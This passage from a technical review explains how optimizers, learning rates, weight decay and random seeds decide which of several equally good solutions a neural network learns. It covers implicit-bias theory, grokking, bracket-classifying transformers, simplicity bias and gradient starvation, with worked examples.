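Even without weight decay, the choice of optimizer can change where a trained model ends up along its flat directions. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent brings the two-weight model to (2, 1), where it predicts 0 for the unseen input (1, −2). Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope, changes both weights by equal amounts. This is because the slopes are 2r and r, where r is the error on the training example, so they always have the same sign. If the steps shrink over time, the weights settle at (5/3, 5/3), and the model predicts −5/3 for (1, −2).

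Adam, long the default optimizer for large networks, also ends at (5/3, 5/3) here. It divides a running average of each weight's slope by the square root of a running average of the squared slope, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. The first weight's slope is always twice the second's, but the division cancels this factor of two if ε is negligible, so both weights move equally. If ε is much larger than the slopes, the divisor is nearly the same for both weights, and Adam moves toward (2, 1), as gradient descent does.

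The starting weights still matter. From (1, 0), gradient descent ends at (2.2, 0.6), where the model predicts 1, while sign descent adds 1 to each weight and ends at (2, 1), where the model predicts 0. Gradient descent preserves w₁ − 2w₂, and sign descent on this example preserves w₁ − w₂. The optimizer determines which combination of the starting weights stays fixed during training.

### Each optimizer's own distance

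On a linear model, gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution nearest its starting point. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, give a proof that extends to other optimizers. They show that a step on one training example lowers the squared distance to every interpolating solution by the same amount, so no step changes which solution is nearest.

Mirror descent uses a different measure of distance. It starts from a smooth, strictly convex function ψ of the weights, called the potential, and applies the gradient step, with learning rate η, to the slopes of ψ instead of to the weights:

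∇ψ(new weights) = ∇ψ(old weights) − η∇L

The matching distance from w′ to w is the Bregman divergence,

D(w, w′) = ψ(w) − ψ(w′) − ∇ψ(w′) · (w − w′)

which is the gap between ψ at w and a straight-line estimate of it made from w′. If ψ is half the squared length of the weight vector, D is half the squared ordinary distance and the update is gradient descent. With small enough steps, mirror descent on a linear model ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest D from the start.

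Take ψ = |w₁|^q + |w₂|^q for the two-weight model. From a zero start, the slopes of ψ stay in the ratio 2 to 1, so w₁/w₂ is 2 to the power 1/(q − 1):

| q | Final weights | Prediction for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | (2.50, 0.00) | 2.49 |
| 2 (gradient descent) | (2.00, 1.00) | 0.00 |
| 3 | (1.85, 1.31) | −0.77 |
| 10 | (1.71, 1.58) | −1.46 |
| Limit of large q | (1.67, 1.67) | −1.67 |

For large q, the potential depends almost entirely on the largest weight, and the end point approaches the solution whose largest weight is smallest. Sign descent ends exactly at that solution, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the size of the largest weight is neither smooth nor strictly convex. With a single training example, though, sign descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point, wherever it starts, if distance is measured by the largest change in any weight.

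For nonlinear networks, the result is approximate. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, assume that training starts close to the zero-loss set and that the network's derivatives are bounded nearby. Mirror descent then reaches a perfect fit whose distance from the fit nearest the start is small compared with the distance from the start to the set. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each trained network was closer to its own start, by the distance its potential defines, than any network trained from another start or with another potential. The tests compared only the solutions they found, which may not include the nearest one.

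The potential with q = 10 also gave higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10 than ordinary SGD, while a potential close to q = 1, which favors few large weights, gave lower accuracy. This ranking surprised Azizan and colleagues, since many people expect sparse networks to generalize well.

### Margins in classification

With cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow. Suppose the two-weight model is a classifier and the training input (2, 1) belongs to the positive class. The loss approaches zero only as 2w₁ + w₂ goes to infinity, so the weights keep growing, and the predicted class depends only on their direction. From a zero start, gradient descent keeps the weights along (2, 1) and sign descent keeps them along (1, 1). For the unseen input (2, −3), gradient descent's direction gives 4 − 3 = 1, the positive class, and sign descent's gives 2 − 3 = −1, the negative class. The starting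 weights matter less than in regression. Gradient descent still preserves their component along (1, −2), but this component becomes a vanishing share of the growing weight vector.

A classifier's margin is its smallest output on the correct side over the training examples, after the weights are scaled to size 1. Gradient descent tends to the weight direction with the largest margin when "size" means ordinary length. Sign descent does the same when "size" means the largest single weight in absolute value. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, review which networks these results cover and add new results for Adam. Many of the results concern homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, where multiplying all the weights by z multiplies the output by z^L, with L usually the number of layers.

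| Optimizer | Networks | Size used in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Linear and homogeneous | Ordinary length |
| Sign descent | Linear and homogeneous | Largest weight |
| Adam, rapidly shrinking learning rate | Linear and smooth homogeneous | Largest weight |
| Adam, constant learning rate | Homogeneous with L above 2 | A weighted length that differs between runs |

For homogeneous networks, the theorems show only that a limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, which a direction can satisfy without having the largest margin.

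The last row is the new result, and it assumes a constant learning rate, which is more common than the schedule in the row above. At a constant rate, the loss falls exponentially, and the squared gradients shrink as fast as old values decay in Adam's running average. The relative sizes of these averages then stop changing, so each weight keeps a relative learning rate that depends on the history of the run. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single convex measure of size, apart from a constant, can describe where Adam ends up for all datasets and starting weights. In the narrowest such networks, with one neuron per layer, changing only the starting weights can move the limiting direction continuously, whereas the influence of the starting weights fades in linear classifiers trained by gradient descent.

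These proofs assume full-batch training in continuous time with ε = 0. If training continues until the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent, and earlier theorems for that regime apply, with the margin measured using ordinary Euclidean length.

AdamW adds weight decay separately from Adam's scaled gradient. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li, who showed for smooth models and losses that AdamW's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a bound on the largest weight. Adam's scaled gradient is at most about 1 for each weight, while decay of strength d pulls a weight w toward zero by d|w|, so decay is the larger term once |w| exceeds the bound of 1/d. In the two-weight regression model, d = 0.1 gives a bound of 10, which allows much of the solution line. With d = 0.5, the bound of 2 allows only the segment from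 (2, 1) to (1.5, 2), where the predictions for (1, −2) run from 0 to −2.5. With d = 0.6, only (5/3, 5/3) remains.

Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have adopted for language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the gradient matrix into separate input-output directions and gives them all equal strength. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that an idealized version, used to train linear classifiers, tends to the largest margin when weight size is measured by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch an input.

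Practical Muon only approximates the equal strengths, using five rounds of a polynomial formula, and adds a stabilizing constant, 10⁻⁷ by default. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for linear classifiers with small enough steps, this version tends to gradient descent's margin rather than idealized Muon's. In its example, the only training input is the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent learns diagonal weights in the ratio 2, and idealized Muon in the ratio 1. Five rounds of the formula without the stabilizing constant give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither margin.

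With the constant included, the ratio eventually returns to 2, because the formula is nearly linear for tiny inputs, which makes the update proportional to the gradient. But five rounds multiply a tiny input by about 485, so at the default setting the ratio returns to 2 only when the gradient's norm is well below 10⁻⁹. Most training ends long before that, so the theorem may not describe the networks people use.

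### When several features predict the label

The two-weight model also shows why optimizers may weight redundant features differently. Both inputs help predict the target, and the first is twice as large as the second. Gradient descent gives the first input twice as much weight, while sign descent weights them equally.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar difference for two-layer ReLU networks with a fixed output layer, unlimited training data and a simplified loss. One input coordinate nearly separates the two classes, and a second helps with the remaining cases. Gradient descent learns to use only the first coordinate, while sign descent learns to use both.

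Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks to separate images of the digit 0, all with a red patch in the corner, from images of 1 and 2, all with a green patch. Either the digit or the color was enough to fit the data. When they swapped the colors at test time, the network trained with Adam still classified 86% of the images by digit, compared with 66.6% for the one trained with SGD.

The ranking of optimizers can reverse when the dataset changes. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, but Muon overtook SGD as they made the pixel brighter. They attribute this to SGD first learning whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns both at once. Learning the stronger feature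 first therefore helps when that feature is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel, contrary to earlier claims that it generally hurts when misleading features are present.

A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues tested generalization to unseen pairs of input and output sources. A linear network had seven input sources and seven output sources, each with its own layer, joined by a shared hidden layer. The task for every pair was to map the same four numbers to the same four vectors, but each input source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. The network trained with SGD learned a shared representation and gave the right vectors for the other 35 pairs. Training with an exact, momentum-free version of Muon fitted the 14 training pairs equally well, but the network failed on the rest.

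Muon can also do better on rare cases, though this may be partly due to how it handles irrelevant inputs. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe a task where the label depends on one of three pairs of signals. The rarest pair determines the label in 10% of cases, and on these Muon reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for SGD with momentum and 56.0% for Adam. When they froze the first-layer weights from irrelevant background inputs at their starting values, accuracy on the rare cases rose to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam. Muon's advantage thus depended on training those weights, so a preference for rare features alone can't explain it.

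### Learning rates and sharp solutions

The learning rate η also limits which solutions training can reach. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to a minimum by 1 − ηh along a direction with curvature h, so the distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights leave the solution. A large learning rate therefore rules out sharp solutions, meaning those with high curvature.

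In the plain two-weight model, every solution has the same curvature, so the limit excludes either all of them or none. If the model instead stores its weights as squares, w₁ = u² and w₂ = v², the curvature along the solution line is 20 + 8w₁. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a limit of 200, which excludes no solutions. A rate of 0.06 gives a limit of 33.3, which excludes every solution with w₁ above 5/3, including (2, 1). The remaining solutions all predict less than −5/3 for (1, −2).

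Real networks often train close to this limit. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) reviews experiments in which the largest curvature rises during training to about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability. Wu, Wang and Fazel also fitted 30 noisy points with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,000 neurons. As they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.5, the fitted curve had fewer straight pieces and followed the noise less.

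The limit's implications for new inputs depend on the data. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks with squared error and curvature below 2/η. It proves that if the inputs lie in a few low-dimensional regions, the gap between training and test error shrinks as the training set grows, at a rate that depends on the regions' dimension. If the inputs lie on a sphere, however, then for any labels, some network memorizes them at low curvature. For 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, a curvature of 1.003 is enough, so any learning rate up to about 1.99 permits memorization. The paper doesn't show that training finds such networks.

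Label-noise SGD adds a fresh random error to the target at each step, which moves the weights even at solutions that are already stable. Suppose the squared-weights model starts at a perfect fit, with a learning rate of 0.01 and errors of +1 or −1. A positive error raises u by 4% and v by 2%, and a negative one lowers them by the same percentages. One error of each kind leaves u about 0.16% smaller, because 1.04 × 0.96 = 0.9984, but v only about 0.04% smaller. Training then restores the fit by enlarging both weights. It raises u by about twice the percentage of v, which isn't enough to offset u's larger decrease, so u shrinks overall and v grows.

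Repeating this many times slowly moves the weights toward (0, 5), the flattest solution, where the model predicts −10 for (1, −2). If the true weights were (2, 1), this drift would make the model worse. Wu and colleagues cite theorems by Damian, Ma and Lee and by Li, Wang and Arora for more general models. Under suitable assumptions, if label-noise SGD converges, the sum of the curvatures at the end is at most of order 1/η.

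In some models, the flattest perfect fit recovers the true function exactly, given enough random data. Wu and colleagues describe proofs of this for matrix sensing, where the task is to reconstruct a simple matrix from random measurements, and for networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. Both proofs concern the flattest solution, regardless of which method finds it.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that Adam also drifts near the zero-loss set, but reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries rather than the sum of the entries themselves. This helped recover sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks, where the Hessian is diagonal on average, but it can worsen generalization when the Hessian isn't diagonal.

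### Choosing a learning rule for modular addition

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, Sager and colleagues varied how a network learned to add modulo 31. They trained with weight decay on 60% of the sums, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Some of their learning rules fed Adam a signal other than the gradient. In feedback alignment, for example, fixed random matrices carry the error back through the network. Three artificial rules added a random push at right angles to the gradient. The first drew a new push at each step, the second kept the push fixed for the whole run, and the third fixed its direction but shrank it as the loss fell.

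To compare the rules, they measured q, the length of the part of the weight vector that lies in the null space, along the flat directions. In the two-weight model q is |w₁ − 2w₂|/√5, which is 0 at (2, 1) and about 0.75 at (5/3, 5/3). The averages over three seeds for six of the nine rules were:

| Signal passed to Adam | q at epoch 300 | q at epoch 15,000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 14.3 | 5.9 | Generalized |
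| Gradient plus fresh pushes | 15.4 | 5.3 | Generalized |
| Gradient plus a fading push | 21.9 | 6.6 | Generalized |
| Gradient plus a fixed push | 48.9 | 51.8 | Memorized |
| Feedback alignment | 28.5 | 26.6 | Memorized |
| Signs of the gradient | 49.1 | 134.7 | Memorized |

At epoch 300, all 27 runs got every training sum right and every held-out sum wrong. Even then, q was at most 22.02 in the runs that later generalized and at least 27.71 in those that never did.

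Weight decay shrinks the null-space component of the weights unless another force opposes it. If a constant push of size b opposes decay of strength d, that component settles at length b/d. With d = 0.001, a push of only 0.01 leaves a component of length 10. This simplified calculation ignores Adam's scaling and treats the null space as fixed, but it fits the artificial rules, since fresh pushes tend to cancel, a fading push disappears, and a fixed push remains.

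No common threshold on q early in training predicts whether a network will generalize. Sager and colleagues varied one setting at a time, with five seeds for each value. Ordinary Adam with weak decay of 0.0001 had an average q of 31.3 at epoch 300, above the lowest value for the memorizing rules, yet all five runs generalized. With a fixed push, making the updates follow the gradient more closely lowered q and raised test accuracy. But one run with q = 24.9 met their criterion for grokking, while another with q = 18.6 did not. The clean separation between the nine rules may therefore partly reflect other differences between them.

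Ordinary optimizers made less difference. Adam, Muon and seven others all generalized, and checks found the same circular method of addition in each trained network. One of them, Lion, reduces its updates to signs as the memorizing rule does, so using signs alone doesn't prevent generalization. Lion probably generalized because it adds weight decay to the gradient before taking the sign, so decay can still set the direction of an update when the gradient is small. The memorizing rule took the signs from the gradient alone.

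The rules that generalized differed in how many neurons carried out the addition. With Adam, the outgoing weights were concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to have equal length for every neuron in that layer, the number rose to 254. Without the rescaling, weight decay had outweighed the gradients of neurons where they were small, leaving those neurons nearly unused. Accuracy on held-out sums was similar, at 99.8% with Adam and 97.6% with equal-length gradients.

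The two kinds of network differed more when they were trained on a new task. The concentrated network learned subtraction in an average of 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out network and 1,410 for one trained from scratch. Much of the advantage came from its nearly unused neurons, which could be used for the new task. For multiplication, which doesn't use the same circular representation of the numbers, both pretrained networks were slower than one trained from scratch.

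## Transformers that learn different rules from the same bracket strings

Unlike modular addition, where every unseen sum has one correct answer, some tasks leave the correct answer open because several simple rules fit all the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on such a task, classifying strings of brackets. Every network correctly classified at least 99% of new strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, some networks accepted every string and a few rejected every one.

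### The task

The network takes a string of up to 40 brackets and outputs true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Some networks turned out to use a third rule, which depends only on whether the first bracket is an opening one.

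| String | Equal count | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | True |
| (()( | False | False | True |
| )( | True | False | False |
|)( | True | False | True |

The training set had 200,000 different strings, half of them properly nested and half with unequal counts. The equal-count rule and the nesting rule give the same labels to all of these strings. The off-distribution test used 1,000 strings like the last two in the table, with equal counts but improper nesting. Li and colleagues score a network by the share of these test strings that it rejects, so a network that follows the equal-count rule scores 0% and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%. A score of 0% is consistent with the training data, which contain no strings of this kind.

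The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data.

### Depth and weight decay

Of the 270 networks, 66 scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three of them rejected every test string. Many of the deeper networks scored in between and followed neither rule exactly.

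| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 used the first symbol, the rest equal counts | All 60 used equal counts |
| 2 | Leaned toward nesting | Leaned further toward nesting |
| 3 | Spread widely | Shifted toward equal counts, but still varied |

Depth probably matters because checking the nesting takes two steps. A network has to count the brackets of each kind before each position, then check whether the closing ones ever outnumbered the opening ones. Two layers can do these steps in turn, while a single layer has to classify the whole string directly from the individual brackets and their positions. But adding layers doesn't always favor nesting. Only 2% of the two-layer networks scored below 20%, while the most common score among three-layer networks was near zero.

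The 18 networks that used the first symbol scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. They can't have used this rule on the training data, where it gets half of the false strings wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that later training suppressed it only on strings like those in the training set. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had scored about 55% earlier in training, which supports this explanation. Weight decay may remove such leftovers, since no network trained with decay ended up using the first symbol.

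Weight decay favored different rules at different depths. It pushed two-layer networks toward nesting, and with a decay of 0.01 all 30 of them scored above 50%. But it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward equal counts. This may be because decay favors small weights, and the rule that needs the smallest weights depends on the depth.

The number of heads made no significant difference at any depth, but the kind of network did. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and every LSTM that learned the training task scored above 60%.

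### What remains for the seed

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's settings predict whether it learns the nesting rule, though they didn't measure how much of the variation each setting explains. They fitted a predictor on 150 of the networks, using only depth, number of heads and weight decay. They then tested it on pairs of the remaining networks, one that follows the nesting rule and one that doesn't, and it correctly picked the one that does in 95% of pairs. Some of these comparisons are easy, though, because one-layer networks never learn nesting.

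With the same settings, changing either the starting weights or the data order moved the score by at least 10 points in many cases, and by more than 90 points in the most extreme. The two had about equally large effects.

In a later study, *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 networks on the same task, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Most followed the equal-count rule, but some followed the nesting rule, and the average score was 31%.

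Some of the variation may be due to when training stopped. In Li and colleagues' runs, networks generally took longer to settle on nesting than on equal counts, often long after they had learned the training task. By the end of training, only 53% of the transformers had settled near either rule. The results from the 270 networks also don't show whether a flat path connects the two rules, since different starting weights may lead to separate low-loss regions.

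### Changing the odds without favoring either rule

Wang and Murfet also changed how often networks learned each rule by adding training strings that both rules reject. Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lower learning coefficient when two have equal loss, so they first estimated how giving each training string more weight would change the coefficient of networks that followed each rule.

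Two kinds of strings stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), are properly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as )))(, have counts that differ by two, and the closing brackets are in the lead for at least as much of the string as the opening ones. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the ordinary false strings with extra strings of one kind or the other, then trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

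| Training data | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | Mostly equal counts, some nesting |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.4% | All 100 used equal counts |
| More almost-equal strings | 49.7% | More nesting |

The almost-nested strings removed the variation between seeds, although they contain no evidence against nesting. The mix of training examples can therefore influence which rule a network learns, even when every example fits both rules.

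The learning coefficient predicted the direction of both changes, but only one worked as planned. The almost-nested strings raised the coefficient of networks that used nesting and left the others nearly unchanged. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise the coefficient of networks that used equal counts, but they lowered it for both kinds of network, and more for those that used nesting. Wang and Murfet think the almost-nested strings had the larger effect partly because they are rare in the original data. Only about 0.5% of randomly generated strings are almost nested, compared with 3.7% that are almost equal.

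### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network's internal activity on ordinary strings reveals how it will treat the test strings. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. At the end of the string, some heads separated the positions by whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. In `())(`, for example, they do so only at the third position. A head that attends mainly to that position, or mainly to the other three, is tracking violations of the nesting rule.

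Li and colleagues flagged a network if at least one head did this on 80% or more of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of the flagged ones scored above 50% on the test strings. They flagged only 68% of all the networks that scored that high, so some networks leaned toward nesting without a detectable head of this kind.

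In the ranking test, using the heads ranked 85% of pairs correctly, compared with 95% using the training settings. But when the test networks had a combination of depth and decay absent from the predictor's data, using the heads ranked 73% correctly, while using the training settings ranked only 54% correctly, barely better than chance.

To see whether this attention causes the nesting behavior, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on the test strings depended on the type of head:

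- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Networks with these heads scored lower after the change, as one would expect if the heads help to implement the nesting rule.
- Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if closing brackets are still in the lead at the end of the string, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads scored higher after the change, so this attention had been working against the nesting rule.

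Both types are more common in networks that follow the nesting rule, so a pattern can predict a behavior even if it suppresses that behavior. Changing one head at a time gave the same result, but the effects were smaller.

However, this result depends on which strings Li and colleagues used to classify the heads. They found it when they classified heads by their attention on the test strings. When they instead used attention on ordinary strings, which is the information the prediction uses, removing the patterns tended to lower the score for both types. This may be because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to attending to violations on the test strings. The evidence that predictive heads can work against nesting is therefore strongest for heads classified on the test strings.

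Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* that removing the internal signal for nesting depth had little effect on networks that predict closing brackets, while blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy by about 97 points.

### Seeds that split between rules of grammar

Similar splits occur in small language models that learn to turn statements into questions. The model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't" instead of "does".

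Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers on questions that fit both rules, along with statements that the model only had to repeat. They trained 50 seeds on each mix of statements, and every network was perfect on questions like those in training. When none of the repeated statements had a clause inside the subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", no seed learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. When the two kinds of statement were mixed, some seeds learned it and others didn't. As with the almost-nested strings, examples that don't directly distinguish between the rules changed how likely a network was to learn each one.

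Larger networks don't necessarily behave more alike across seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 seeds per setting on the same task. When the training mix favored the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which one. The split also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on these sentences, so it wasn't an artifact of counting answers as right or wrong.

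*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives and found that only predicting every word in the sequence consistently led to the hierarchical rule. This objective also trains the network to predict the words of the original statement, so it adds requirements to the training loss instead of choosing between equally good solutions. Ahuja and colleagues also removed selected attention heads and found parts of a single trained network that followed each rule, even when the whole network mostly followed one.

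Li and colleagues tested their prediction method on 79 question-forming networks that differed essentially only in seed. In 59 of them, an early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model produced the question. The published figures imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly used the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The heads therefore help predict which rule a network uses when the training settings can't. Removing the attention pattern changed the average score by less than one point, so there is no sign that the pattern causes the behavior.

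Some of Qin and colleagues' networks never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules kept swinging during training, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. In these mixtures, the runs that did settle ended near 0% or 100% accuracy on the separating sentences. For the others, the result depends on when training stops, even with the same seed and data.

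## Classifiers given several perfectly predictive features

In the bracket task, the seed often determined which rule a network learned, but image classifiers trained from different seeds usually agree, even when the training data leave the choice just as open. Suppose every training image shows either a red circle, labeled 0, or a blue square, labeled 1. A network can fit these labels perfectly by color, by shape or by a mixture of the two. A conflict test then presents a red square. A network that outputs 0 is relying on color, and one that outputs 1 is relying on shape.

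### Color, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two standard classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images built from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. In some training sets, color and shape each predicted the label perfectly, and in others, shape and texture did. The remaining feature was irrelevant to the label. They measured how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the networks' upper layers. Color was much easier to read than shape, and shape was much easier to read than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable feature was even harder to read than before training, although it predicted every label.

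Untrained networks showed the same order, so Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining a network before training to predict, with little compute, which features it will use. But the features present in a network's layers may differ from those its answers depend on.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects that varied in color, shape, scale and orientation. Each feature had three classes, and all four features predicted the label perfectly in training. The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of features and scored each network separately for each feature, by how often its answer matched that feature. A network that follows only color scores 100% for color and 33.3%, the chance rate, for each of the others.

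All three architectures (a feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) scored near 100% for color, with little variation across ten random starts. When Scimeca and colleagues left color out, the networks relied on scale instead. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none of these features explained all their answers.

A network could fit the training data without using color. Scimeca and colleagues trained another network on all the combinations, labeled by orientation, and it also fitted the original training data. They then found a curved path through weight space from a color network to an orientation network, along which the loss on the original data stayed essentially zero. The networks along most of the path sorted by color before switching to orientation. Moving along flat directions can therefore turn a network that sorts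 by color into one that sorts by orientation. No one has shown such a connection for the bracket rules.

### Simple features and complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature is negative for one class and positive for the other, so the boundary needs only one piece. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate over five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

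Networks trained on one linear feature and many five-slab features used only the linear one, even when there were 249 slab features. Shuffling the linear feature's values between examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features had no effect. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slabs.

For a simplified version, Shah and colleagues proved what weights result. The data have *d* inputs: a linear feature with values −1 and 1, a three-slab feature with values −1, 0 and 1, and noise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of *k* neurons starts from small random weights. After a few steps of gradient descent, with high probability, each neuron's weights have these sizes:

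- about 2/√k on the linear feature
- at most about 1/(√(dk) log d) on the three-slab feature

The ratio between them grows roughly as √d, and the slab weights hardly move from their starting values. This is probably because the slab feature has the same average in both classes if its two outer values are equally common, so a network that is still nearly linear gets almost no gradient from it.

Shah and colleagues also stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were slightly less reliable than the digits. But networks can also rely on a simple feature when it is less reliable than the alternatives. When the linear feature was right 95% of the time and the slab features were always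 right, the networks still followed the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data.

Later work confirms the basic result. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each of ten digits with its own kind of photograph during training, then paired them randomly at test time. About 99% of the networks' answers followed the digit. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks trained on textures rely on a few coarse patterns, even though the many fine patterns predict the label better.

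### Gradient starvation

Once a network predicts the labels well from one feature, little error remains to train it on the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In its example, every member of a class has one feature and only some have a second. Either feature identifies the class with certainty, but the network learns the rarer one slowly, and its predictions remain uncertain for examples that have only that feature.

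Suppose a classifier has two features of different size, with inputs (*s*, 1) for the positive class and (−*s*, −1) for the negative class, where *s* > 1, and targets 1 and −1. Either feature alone is enough for a perfect fit. In a linear model that starts at zero, each gradient step changes the large feature's weight *s* times as much as the small feature's. The large feature's values are also *s* times as big, so its contribution to the output grows *s*² times as fast. Both weights stop changing when the error reaches zero.

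A model that stores each weight as a square, w = u², magnifies the difference, because each u grows in proportion to its own size. With both stored numbers starting at 0.1, training ends at these weights:

| Size *s* of the large feature | Linear model | Small feature's share of output | Squared weights | Small feature's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 50% | (0.50, 0.50) | 50% |
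| 2 | (0.40, 0.20) | 20% | (0.47, 0.07) | 7% |
| 3 | (0.30, 0.10) | 10% | (0.32, 0.03) | 3% |

Without the large feature, the small feature's weight would reach 1 in both models. For *s* = 2, the features conflict on the test input (2, −1). The linear model outputs 0.6 and the squared-weights model about 0.86, so both outputs have the large feature's sign. The weights (0, 1) would fit the training data just as well but give an output of −1 on this input.

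Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, but its gradient shrinks as the network fits the data. In a two-class problem, the gradient for an example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the network's output, signed so that positive values favor the correct class. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.0025 when z reaches 6, so the remaining features then get about 1/200 of the gradient they got at first.

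In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in wide networks trained with cross-entropy and a small weight penalty, when two features of unequal strength partly overlap across the training examples. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights.

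One test of spectral decoupling used colored digits, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. In training, the color agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, but at test time it agreed only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used color, but made less confident predictions from it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

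The features in this test weren't equally predictive, because random label errors meant that the digit's shape predicted the labels only 75% of the time. Ordinary training therefore had a reason to favor color. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) started networks from a solution that used only the digit, and training pulled them back toward color even with strong penalties meant to prevent it. The accuracy of spectral decoupling also depended on the starting weights in their experiments. It reached 49.8% from a random start, 65.5% after ordinary training, and 69.8% from a representation built to contain several useful features.

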